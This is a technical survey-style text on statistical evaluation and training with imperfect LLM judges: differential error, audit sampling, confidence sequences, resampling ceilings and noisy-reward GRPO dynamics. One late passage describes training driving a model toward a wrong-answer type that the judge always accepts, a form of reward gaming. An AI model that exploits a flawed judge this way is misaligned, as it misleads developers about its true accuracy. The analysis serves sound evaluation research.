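Developers often use a judge to decide whether a new version of a system is better than the old one. If the judge kept its old error rates, it would accept a share FPR(old) + J(old) × p(new) of the new version's outputs. The amount by which the actual judged rate differs from this is the differential error, δ:

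δ = [TPR(new) − TPR(old)] × p(new) + [FPR(new) − FPR(old)] × [1 − p(new)].

Subtracting the old version's judged rate, FPR(old) + J(old) × p(old), leaves

q(new) − q(old) = δ + J(old) × [p(new) − p(old)].

The difference between two versions' judged scores equals the true difference multiplied by J(old), plus the differential error δ. Li gives this identity in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* and traces it to older work on misclassification in statistics. It is exact and needs no assumption about the judge. If δ is zero and J(old) is positive, the judge may understate an improvement but cannot reverse it. If δ has the opposite sign to the improvement and is larger in magnitude than J(old) times the improvement, the better version gets the lower score.

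This can happen with quite ordinary error rates:

| Version | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Judged success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 50% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 50.0% |
| New | 53% | 0.85 | 0.05 | 47.4% |

The new version is three points better, but the judge accepts its outputs five points less often, whether they are correct or wrong, so δ is −5 points. The true gain adds only 0.80 × 3 = 2.4 points to the measured score, which therefore falls by 2.6 points.

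Correcting the new score with the old error rates makes this worse. It gives (0.474 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 46.75%, which is 6.25 points too low. In general the error is δ / J(old), because dividing by J(old) restores the true difference to its full size but also enlarges δ. The raw comparison is off by 5.6 points and the corrected one by 6.25. With the same judge and a true gain of 30 points, the raw comparison would be off by 11 points and the corrected one still by 6.25. Old error rates are therefore more useful when versions are far apart, though a developer hardly needs them to tell such versions apart.

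A judge can also mislead when it treats both versions the same way. The true difference comes only from tasks that one version solves and the other fails, so the result depends on how well the judge grades those tasks. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, a new version solves ten that the old one failed and fails five that the old one solved. The new solutions are hard to recognize, so J is 0.3 on those ten tasks, and it is 0.8 on the other five. The true change is a gain of five percentage points, but Li's formula for this case gives a judged change of (10 × 0.3 − 5 × 0.8) / 100, a loss of one percentage point.

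Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can still put a model's score up to ten points too high or too low. Without further information, its ranking of two models is certain to be right only if their scores are more than 20 points apart. They also describe a judge that marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own. If every model it grades correctly answers every question the judge does, the judge ranks the models in exactly the reverse order, because a better model disagrees with more of the judge's wrong answers and is marked down each time.

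### Reusing error rates on real and simulated systems

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured what happens when an evaluator corrects two models' scores using judge error rates measured on only one of them. The models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic subjects. Two judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler set aside a third of the questions for calibration. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

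| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw verdicts | Both corrected with Qwen's error rates | Each corrected with its own error rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

In all four cases, the shared correction moved the estimate further from the truth, and the 95% interval excluded zero, so an evaluator would have been confident in the wrong winner. The biology judges were much worse at grading Gemma (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen (0.38 and 0.53). Correcting each model's score with the judge's error rates on that model removed the false confidence, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

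The judges' task was unusually hard because they could not see the answer. A judge with a reference answer would normally have a much higher J. The mathematics results are more worrying for ordinary use. In those results, J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the difference in J between the two models was small enough to be due to chance.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values as warning signs. These may not be enough. In the example of the old and new versions, the judge's J is 0.80 for both, but the comparison still ranks them in the wrong order. An evaluator should also compare the TPRs and FPRs.

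*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) extends the problem to a whole leaderboard. It assumes that the judge's error rates depend on features of the run, such as its length, and not on which agent produced it. The average error rates can still differ between agents, for example if one agent produces longer runs and the judge often rejects long successful runs, as judges did in AgentRewardBench. If every agent's score is then corrected with the same pair of error rates, the remaining error in each score has the same form as before, δ / J, with the calibration set taking the place of the old version. Two agents swap ranks whenever the difference between their errors favors the weaker agent and is larger than the true difference between their scores.

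Ameur and colleagues then simulated four agents on a partly synthetic benchmark. They gave the correction the judge's exact average error rates, so any remaining bias came from reusing those rates. The largest bias was 24.5 points. The 95% intervals contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time, and the corrected scores never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. The researchers chose how strongly the judge's accuracy varied, so the simulation shows how badly the correction can fail but not how often it fails.

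An evaluator could measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of run, but this takes many labels. When runs were divided into 48 kinds by length, task family and use of tools, 600 calibration labels provided enough examples for kinds that made up only 21% of the target agent's runs. Using 4,800 labels raised this share to 80%, but the corrected scores were still off by 7.7 points on average.

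### Auditing a random sample

The evaluator does not need to assume stable error rates if people label a random sample of the outputs the judge is scoring. The simplest way to use these labels is *prediction-powered inference*, in which the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error on the labeled sample from the judged success rate. A false acceptance counts as +1, a false rejection as −1 and a correct verdict as 0.

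In the earlier example, the judge's verdicts give the new version a score of 47.4%. On a large random sample, they would average 5.6 points below the labels, so the estimate is 47.4 + 5.6, or 53%, which is correct. The evaluator doesn't need to know the judge's TPR or FPR, and the judge's errors can be random, systematic or differential. The method does assume that the labels are right and that the labeled outputs are a random sample of the ones the judge scored.

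The verdicts can also narrow the confidence interval. With 200 labels and a very large number of verdicts, the 95% interval in this example extends about 4.4 points on each side, compared with 6.9 points for the labels alone. A poor judge can widen the interval by adding more noise than it removes. A tuned version of the method, PPI++, therefore gives the verdicts a weight that depends on how well they track the labels. If J is zero, the weight is zero and the estimate is the average label.

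*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with the Rogan–Gladen correction. It proves that, for yes-or-no labels and large random samples, PPI++ is as precise as any method can be, and that Rogan–Gladen is less precise than even the untuned version unless the judge is perfect. In simulations with a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.40, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

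They then tried the methods on human votes comparing pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes (41 to 49 per pair) as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. The standard formula gives an interval about 25 points wide for 45 votes without a judge, so these judges, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, added nothing useful.

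Lee and colleagues defend the Rogan–Gladen correction for cases where the share of correct outputs may differ between the calibration set and the new test, because the calibration set is old or was assembled to contain plenty of wrong answers. If the shares do differ, prediction-powered estimates are biased, while Rogan–Gladen remains accurate as long as the TPR and FPR have not changed. For a new agent, the audit is the safer choice, because evaluators can guarantee a random sample by drawing one but can't guarantee that a judge's error rates will carry over.

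A random sample can still be unrepresentative. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead of Qwen, but by 14.9 and 13.7 points instead of 4.8. When the judge is this weak, the estimate depends almost entirely on the labels, and the labeled third of the questions probably favored Gemma by chance.

An audit can select doubtful cases more often than others, provided that the evaluator knows each output's chance of selection and gives more weight to outputs that were less likely to be selected. This method is called *inverse-probability weighting*. The version that Ameur and colleagues recommend starts by predicting the chance that each output is correct. If people label an output, the evaluator divides the difference between the label and the prediction by the output's chance of selection, then adds the result to the prediction.

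Suppose a wrong output has a predicted 0.9 chance of being correct and a 10% chance of being selected for labeling. Nine times out of ten it isn't labeled, and it contributes 0.9 to the total. One time in ten it is labeled, and it contributes 0.9 + (0 − 0.9) / 0.1, or −8.1. These contributions average 0, the right value for a wrong output. The estimate is unbiased even when predictions are poor, though better predictions make it less noisy. The method requires that every output have a known, nonzero chance of selection, that the draws be independent, that the labels be right, and that no output's prediction use its own label.

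In the four-agent simulation, these audits kept the largest bias below 0.3 points, and their 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time. In the test with 48 kinds of run, auditing a random 12% of outputs gave an average error of about two points. Ameur and colleagues do not report how many labels that was, so the result does not show that the audit needed fewer labels than a large calibration set. Concentrating on doubtful cases helped only a little in their simulations, where choosing outputs uniformly gave a variance about 8% higher than the ideal plan did.

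### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that, however many outputs the judge grades, the best unbiased method multiplies the effective number of labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. They also prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own success rate. In that case, using the judge can at most double the effective number of labels.

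This happens because a strong model makes few errors, and a judge that errs just as often obscures most of the information about them. For example, two judges might each agree with the truth on 90% of the outputs of a model that is right 90% of the time. One accepts about 89% of the correct outputs and none of the wrong ones, which makes 100 labels as informative as up to 180. The other accepts 95% of the correct outputs and 55% of the wrong ones, which makes 100 labels only as informative as about 121.

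Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers. The gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one, and on MMLU it was often far below two. The models they tested date from 2024, but the proof does not depend on which models are used. It covers judges that give yes-or-no verdicts and items chosen for labeling uniformly at random. A judge that reports probabilities can do somewhat better, although prediction-powered estimates with such judges obey a similar limit. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could multiply the effective number of labels by up to four, so the limit matters less where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

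A judge can save even fewer labels when the aim is to compare two versions of an agent. Li derives the effect for a judge with equal error rates on both versions, assuming that their results are equally variable and that the judge's errors on one do not depend on the outcome of the other. The gain for a single score is multiplied by (1 − r) / (1 − s), where r is the correlation between the two versions' results across tasks and s is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. Two versions usually succeed on many of the same tasks, which raises r. If r is 0.6 and the judge's errors are unrelated, a judge that would double the effective number of labels for one score adds only 40% for the comparison. The judge saves more if it tends to make the same mistakes on both versions, because those mistakes cancel.

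Some methods use no trusted labels. They infer each judge's error rates from agreement among several judges, which normally requires at least three judges whose errors are independent given the truth and some features of the task. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) makes the independence assumption more plausible by letting error rates vary with the text of the task. It still recommends trusted labels where people can collect them and independence is doubtful. The shared errors in the audits of judge panels suggest that independence is often doubtful. Ameur and colleagues tested label-free estimation with three simulated judges. As the judges' errors became more dependent, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points, while the error from auditing 10% of the outputs stayed within one point.

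### Stopping an evaluation early

Labels are expensive, so an evaluator may want to check the interval after every few labels and stop once the answer seems clear. But *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the guarantee of an ordinary 95% interval applies only to a sample size fixed in advance. Each extra check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value, and an evaluator who stops at a striking result is likely to stop when it has missed.

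Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and computed an interval after every agent run, up to 3,000 runs. Ordinary intervals contained the true rate after every run in only 53.5% of the audits. A *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals designed to all contain the true rate, did so in 99.5%. Its intervals are wider, so an evaluator who will check the result only once should use the ordinary interval.

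An evaluator can build a confidence sequence by making a series of imaginary bets. For each possible value of p, the evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and bets, run after run, that the results will depart from that value. If the value is true, the bets are fair, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator rejects any value whose stake reaches 20, and the remaining values form the interval. Because the 5% limit applies to the whole series of runs, the evaluator can stop at any time and for any reason.

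The guarantee also covers audits that change over time, as long as each choice uses only past results and every run keeps a known minimum chance of being selected. It assumes that the true success rate stays the same. That holds for a single unchanged agent on independently drawn tasks, but not if developers update the agent partway through, the tasks come in related groups, or the evaluator works through a small fixed benchmark.

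Several recent methods refine this approach. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines several judges, any of which may be biased, with randomly chosen human labels under a long-run budget. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses the judge both to correct the estimated change between two model versions and to choose which prompts people should label. *CELEUS* (2026) applies the betting construction to a model that is fixed before the test questions are drawn. The expensive check can be a human label or another model's verdict. If it is another model's verdict, the guarantee covers the score that model would give, including its errors.

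*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach. The evaluator starts with a range of plausible success rates, updates it after each result, and stops when the range is narrow enough. Bayesian conclusions depend on the starting assumptions and the model of the data, but not on why the evaluator stopped. The tasks must also be in random order, and Inspect, a widely used evaluation program, does not shuffle them by default. If the evaluator treats a judge's verdicts as the truth, the range narrows around q instead of p. For the agent in the repeated-success example, the evaluation would stop early with a narrow range around 86%, although the agent succeeds 95% of the time.

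## Mathematical models of stopping and training with an imperfect judge

Suppose a model keeps writing new answers to a question until the judge accepts one. Each answer is correct with probability p, and the judge accepts it with probability q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p). Correct answers contribute TPR × p of that total, so the chance that the accepted answer is correct is

TPR × p / [TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)].

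With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, the accepted answer is correct 69% of the time (0.18 / 0.26) when p is 0.2 and 32% of the time (0.045 / 0.14) when p is 0.05. The search takes 1/q answers on average, which is 3.8 for the easier question and 7.1 for the harder one, compared with 5 and 20 for a perfect judge. On the harder question, most searches finish quickly because the judge accepts a wrong answer.

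*Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same result in odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR / FPR, here 9, so odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19. J does not determine this ratio, since the lenient and strict judges from the first section have the same J but ratios of 6.3 and 17. When p is 0.05, an accepted answer is correct 25% of the time with the lenient judge and 47% of the time with the strict one. However, it takes about 11 answers on average to get one accepted by the strict judge, compared with about 5 for the lenient judge.

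Most searches have a limit of N attempts. The search returns a correct answer on attempt k if the judge rejects the first k − 1 answers and then accepts a correct one, which has probability (1 − q)^(k − 1) × TPR × p. Adding these up over N attempts gives

chance of returning a correct answer = (TPR × p / q) × [1 − (1 − q)^N].

The term in square brackets is the chance that the judge accepts anything. It approaches 1 as N grows, so the chance of success approaches TPR × p / q and never exceeds it. The table shows this limit for p = 0.05 and the same judge.

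| Attempts allowed | Correct, perfect judge | Correct, imperfect judge | Wrong, imperfect judge | No answer, imperfect judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 86% |
| 5 | 23% | 17% | 36% | 47% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 31% | 65% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 32% | 68% | 0% |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds 7 points of correct answers and 15 points of wrong ones.

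### Tests of the ceiling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) identified this ceiling for coding in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They collected at least 200 programs per model for each task in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They used the benchmark's original unit tests as the judge and a much larger set of tests for the trusted labels. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. For some weak models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate, so no number of attempts would let them catch up.

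*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalyzed these programs and found that the FPR of the original tests rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This seems to conflict with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, but the two can both hold because they measure different things. The FPR is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. For example, if the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accepted every correct program, then at these FPRs 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with only 3% of the strong model's.

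The formula above assumes that p is the same for every task. Because tasks differ in difficulty, answers accepted on later attempts are less likely to be correct than those accepted early. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematical model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results, in which 58% of tasks are easy (p = 0.87) and 42% are hard (p = 0.13). The judge accepts every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. An answer accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. A rejection makes it likely that the task is hard, so the figure falls to 58% on the second attempt, 42% on the third, and eventually 37%.

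This gives a reason to stop even when the compute used by each attempt is ignored. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, a third attempt is expected to do more harm than good, so the search should stop after two rejections. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm, the search should stop after one. In the actual HumanEval data, when the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models that Stroebl and colleagues examined.

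Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same decline in mathematics. They sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted an answer, then had experts recheck a sample of the accepted answers. The experts rejected 28% of the answers to problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. When two language models did the same rechecking, their rejection rates also rose, but to at most 24% in the hardest group. Some of the answers the experts rejected may have been lucky guesses, with a correct final answer but faulty reasoning.

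The pattern follows from the judge's acceptance rate on each question. A judge that accepts every correct answer and has an FPR of 0.10 accepts at least 10% of the answers to any question. If it accepts half of the answers, 11% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it accepts one in eight, 78% are wrong, and if it accepts one in ten, all of them are wrong.

More sampling doesn't remove faulty reasoning either. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions step by step and count those that reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. These false positives persisted across several ways of sampling and selecting solutions. They distorted pass@N the most, since it counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts gives the right answer, even by invalid reasoning.

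As with pass^k, developers should apply the formula to each task and then average the results, rather than apply it to the average p. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on a set of 128 competition mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

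### Judges that give scores

When a judge returns a score, a higher passing mark lowers both the FPR and the TPR. A ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible mark, and Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that the accuracy of accepted answers to a question depends only on p and this curve. As the mark rises, accuracy approaches

s × p / (s × p + 1 − p),

where s is the slope of the curve at its lower left corner, where the judge accepts almost nothing. When p is 0.2, a slope of 9 gives a limit of 69% and a slope of 100 gives 96%. If only correct answers ever receive the top score, accuracy reaches 100% after a finite average number of attempts.

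A common alternative is *best-of-N*, in which the model writes N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Dorner and colleagues show that best-of-N has the same limit as sampling until an answer passes but, under weak assumptions, is less accurate for the same average number of answers.

They also prove that results from small sampling budgets cannot predict results from large ones. The passing mark has to be lenient when the budget is small but can be strict when it is large, and these settings depend on opposite ends of the ROC curve. Two judges can give identical accuracy for the first few samples, after which accuracy stops improving with one judge and becomes perfect with the other. A developer who sees early gains from extra sampling therefore can't tell whether those gains will continue.

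For judges that only accept or reject, measuring the error rates directly can improve forecasts of the success rate. Iyengar estimated the error rates from 32 labeled answers per task and forecast the success rate for budgets of up to 8,192 answers. The forecasts were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for a curve fitted to the early results. The judges in that test were simulated and had known error rates. On real software problems, where the system picked the program with the highest score, the same method was off by 3.3 points and the fitted curve by 1.6.

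*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds the generator's coverage to this theory, meaning how well its outputs cover the good answers. Coverage limits how much a better judge can help, because the judge can select only from the answers that the generator writes.

A strict mark also requires enough attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that filtering an agent's only attempt with a language-model judge lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The judge rejected some correct programs, and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

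### Checking the same answer again

Judging an old answer again is different from judging a new one, because the judge may repeat its earlier verdict. Suppose a loop submits the same wrong answer in every round and stops at the first acceptance, and the judge has a 5% chance of accepting the answer in any given round. If the verdicts are independent, the chance of acceptance within ten rounds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the verdict never changes, the chance is still 5%.

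Real judges probably fall in between. If some wrong answers are more convincing than others, so that repeat verdicts on the same answer have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 14%. This assumes that each answer's chance of acceptance is drawn from a beta distribution, the usual choice for such calculations. To calculate the risk, a developer therefore needs to know both the FPR and how often verdicts on the same answer change.

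Repeated checks can reduce error if the loop combines their verdicts. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that a majority vote over enough independent checks makes the chance of error as small as desired, provided that each check is more likely to be right than wrong. If each check has a 5% chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority of nine independent checks accepts it about three times in 100,000, while a loop that stops at the first acceptance in nine checks accepts it 37% of the time.

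If a judge accepts a wrong answer more than half the time, a majority vote accepts it even more often. In Iyengar's data, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were each accepted by at least six of the eight language-model judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The ceiling falls whenever voting raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct answers, which happened on 61% of the problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ceiling rose on 86% of the questions.

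Many agents revise a rejected output instead of replacing it. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) describes such loops with four rates: the judge's FPR and FNR, the chance that a repair fixes an invalid plan, and the chance that a repair damages a valid one. If v is the chance that a rejected plan was in fact valid, one repair changes the success rate on rejected plans by

(1 − v) × repair rate − v × damage rate.

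Suppose repairs fix 30% of invalid plans and damage 10% of valid ones, and both of the judge's error rates are 0.10. If half of all plans are valid, 10% of the rejected plans are valid, and repairing the rejected plans raises their success rate by 26 percentage points. If 98% of all plans are valid, 84% of the rejected plans are valid, and repairing them lowers their success rate by about 4 points. A false rejection can therefore ruin a valid plan as well as prolong the search. A developer should stop repairing once the plans are good enough that most rejections are false.

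### A stopping rule that limits wrong acceptances

A model that sees the judge's feedback may also find out during a run what the judge accepts. An FPR measured on separate answers then no longer applies. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) presents a stopping rule for this situation. The rule requires past runs with a trusted label for every proposal.

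For each new proposal, the rule calculates an *e-value*, a number that averages at most 1 if the proposal is wrong. The e-value is the payout of an imaginary bet. The software takes the judge's recent scores from the new run and shuffles them with sets of scores from n past runs whose proposals at the same round were wrong. It then divides a stake of 1 among the n + 1 sets, trying to pick out the new run, and receives n + 1 times the amount it staked on that run. If the new proposal is also wrong, the bet cannot make money on average, because nothing distinguishes the new run's scores from the others. A large payout is therefore evidence that the proposal is correct.

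The rule accepts a proposal when its e-value is high enough, with a threshold that allows for the number of rounds. If a developer wants at most 10% of runs to end with a wrong answer and allows 1% for each of ten rounds, the first acceptance requires an e-value of at least 100. The e-value cannot exceed n + 1, where n is the number of wrong proposals from the same round of past runs, so the developer needs at least 99 of them. Hegazy and colleagues reduce this number by tuning the thresholds on the past runs, and they tested the method in simulations and on protein design.

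The guarantee holds no matter how the model adapts to the judge, as long as the new run comes from the same distribution as the past ones. A new version of the model or the judge would break that condition. Runs that accept nothing count as harmless under the 10% limit, so if only one run in five accepts an answer, half of the accepted answers could be wrong without exceeding the limit.

### Stopping at a target score

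A developer might decide to stop training once the judge accepts 95% of a model's outputs. If the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, the judged success rate is 0.10 + 0.80 × p, where p is the model's true success rate. Even a perfect model would have a judged success rate of 90%, so it would almost never reach the 95% threshold on a large test set.

A small batch can meet a 95% acceptance threshold by luck. If the judge accepts 90% of a perfect model's outputs, the model has a 39% chance of getting at least 19 acceptances out of 20, a 6% chance of at least 95 out of 100, and less than one chance in ten million of at least 950 out of 1,000. A developer who checks small batches repeatedly will probably see one meet the threshold eventually, but that batch will be weak evidence of the model's quality.

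A lenient judge has the opposite effect. If it accepts every correct output and half of the wrong ones, the judged rate reaches 95% when the true rate is only 90%. In general, the rule fires at a true success rate of (0.95 − FPR) / J, and the target is unreachable if this value is above 1.

### The training equation

A wrong verdict in training changes the model that writes all later answers, rather than affecting a single answer as it does in a search. Rad and colleagues derived an equation for this effect in GRPO. It tracks b = 1 − p, the share of the model's answers to one prompt that are wrong.

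The judge gives a correct answer an average score of TPR and a wrong one an average score of FPR. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, σ, the gap between them is

(TPR − FPR) / σ = J / σ, where σ = √[q(1 − q)] and q = TPR − J × b.

This gap changes the model's preference for wrong answers, measured by the logarithm of the odds b / (1 − b). The training step moves the preference in proportion to b(1 − b) times the gap, because the model learns from the contrast between correct and wrong answers and sees little contrast when nearly all answers are alike. A small change in the preference then changes b itself by b(1 − b) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

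db/dt = −η (J / σ) b²(1 − b)².

Here t is training time and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The equation describes average behavior when steps are small and groups of answers are very large.

Every factor on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. If J is positive, b falls toward zero and the model eventually gives only correct answers. If J is zero, nothing changes on average. If J is negative, b rises toward one. Rad and colleagues describe the positive case as "rate, not fate" because random judge errors slow training without changing where it ends. In their coding runs with deliberately flipped rewards, the direction of training also changed near J = 0.

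The equation also shows that training speed does not depend on J alone. Suppose one judge rejects 70% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, while another accepts every correct answer and 70% of the wrong ones. Both have a J of 0.30. When 90% of answers are wrong, training is 2.6 times as fast with the first judge, which makes only false rejections, because it accepts so few answers that σ is small. When 10% are wrong, training is 2.6 times as fast with the second judge. On a hard prompt, false acceptances therefore slow training more early on, when most answers are wrong, and false rejections slow it more later, when most are correct.

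### Predicting convergence

Late in training b is small, and the equation simplifies. With a perfect judge, σ is about √b, so db/dt is about −η b^(3/2), and the solution is

b ≈ 4 / (η² t²).

If the judge makes false rejections, σ stops shrinking and settles at σ₀ = √(TPR × FNR). Then db/dt is about −η (J / σ₀) b², and the solution is

b ≈ σ₀ / (η J t).

Solving for t gives the predicted convergence times. Cutting b by a factor of 100 therefore takes 10 times as long with a perfect judge and 100 times as long with one that makes false rejections.

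| FPR | FNR | Time to reach b = 0.01 | Time to reach b = 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 20/η | 200/η |
| 0.10 | 0 | 21/η | 211/η |
| 0 | 0.10 | 33/η | 3,333/η |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 37.5/η | 3,750/η |

False acceptances alone have little effect here. When almost all answers are correct and the judge never rejects a correct one, its few rejections all fall on wrong answers, and dividing by a small σ magnifies their effect. With an FNR of 0.10, the judge also rejects a tenth of the correct answers, so the few rejected wrong answers make little difference.

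These times use only the leading term. Solving the full equation with a starting value of b = 0.5 and both error rates at 0.10 gives about 46/η for the 1% target instead of 37.5/η. The correction is under 1% for the stricter target. The ratios are more useful than the times because a developer would have to estimate the effective η from the early part of the run to calculate the times.

Rad and colleagues also give a simpler rule, that training with a judge whose J is 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect judge. This is right when half the answers are wrong and the judge's two error rates are equal, because σ is then the same as for a perfect judge. Late in training, the rule greatly understates the delay from false rejections. They also cite the late-time laws to explain why false acceptances hurt more than false rejections in their training runs, but those laws imply that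 false rejections hurt more. The runs were short and began with most answers wrong, so the early behavior of the equation explains the result better.

The slow approach also affects rules that stop training when the score levels off. Suppose a developer stops when the judged success rate rises by less than 0.01 percentage points per 1/η of training time. With a perfect judge, training stops when about 0.2% of answers are wrong. With both error rates at 0.10, it stops when about 0.7% are wrong, and the judged success rate is then only 89.4%. The developer could easily mistake this plateau for the limit of the model's ability, although the model is right more than 99% of the time.

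### What the equation leaves out

Real training runs end after a fixed number of steps, so a slower run finishes with a worse model. If training starts at b = 0.5 and stops at 20/η, 1% of answers are still wrong with a perfect judge, compared with 2.7% with a judge whose error rates are 0.10. The claim that judge errors affect the speed of learning but not the final result ("rate, not fate") therefore applies only to a run that can continue as long as needed.

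Many developers also add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which Rad and colleagues include in an extended equation:

db/dt = −η (J / σ) b²(1 − b)² − β b(1 − b) [ln(b / (1 − b)) − ln(b₀ / (1 − b₀))].

Here b₀ is the starting model's share of wrong answers and β is the strength of the penalty. Training now settles where the two terms balance, and judge error changes that point. If half of the starting model's answers are wrong and β is 0.05η, a perfect judge leads to 3.1% wrong answers and a judge with error rates of 0.10 leads to 6.4%, however long training lasts. When J is negative, the penalty stops the model from becoming completely wrong.

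Training also samples only a finite number of answers per prompt. With eight answers, chance moves b above and below the predicted path, and a model that rarely gets a prompt right may never produce a correct answer to learn from. If b starts at exactly 1, the model never produces a correct answer, so training cannot improve it even with a perfect judge.

Each prompt also has its own b and J. A judge with a high average J can have a negative J on some prompts, such as those with a wrong answer key. Training then makes the model worse on those prompts while the model's overall score rises. Ji and colleagues tested a judge that ranked answers worse than chance on the questions where correct answers were rarest, so the prompts with a negative J may often be the hardest ones.

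The judge's error rates can also change as the model changes. Suppose the wrong answers to a prompt come in ten equally common types, and the judge always accepts one type and always rejects the other nine. Its FPR starts at 0.10. Training removes the nine rejected types but doesn't discourage the accepted one, which earns the same reward as a correct answer. Eventually only the accepted type of wrong answer remains, so the FPR rises to 1, and J falls to 0 if the judge accepts every correct answer.

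A theorem from Dorner and colleagues describes the best policy such training could reach under a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as the penalty shrinks to zero. If the judge's verdict on each answer is fixed, this policy gives the same answers as the starting model would if it sampled until the judge accepted, so training has the same accuracy limit as resampling. With p = 0.2, a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, the trained model would be right 69% of the time. If the judge instead erred at random each time it saw an answer, with the same error rates, correct answers would earn an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, and the best policy would give only correct answers.

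### Which outputs gain probability

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that the effect of a reward error depends on whether it changes which outputs gain probability. They analyze a simplified model that chooses among a fixed list of outputs for one prompt. When the outputs share no features, the model's preference for each output changes at the rate

probability of the output × (its reward − the current average reward).

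Training makes an output more likely only if its reward is above average, and the probability of a common output rises faster than that of a rare one. If the judge gives a bad output a reward that is wrong but still below average, the error usually does no harm. If it gives a high reward to a bad output that the model already produces often, the error can dominate training.

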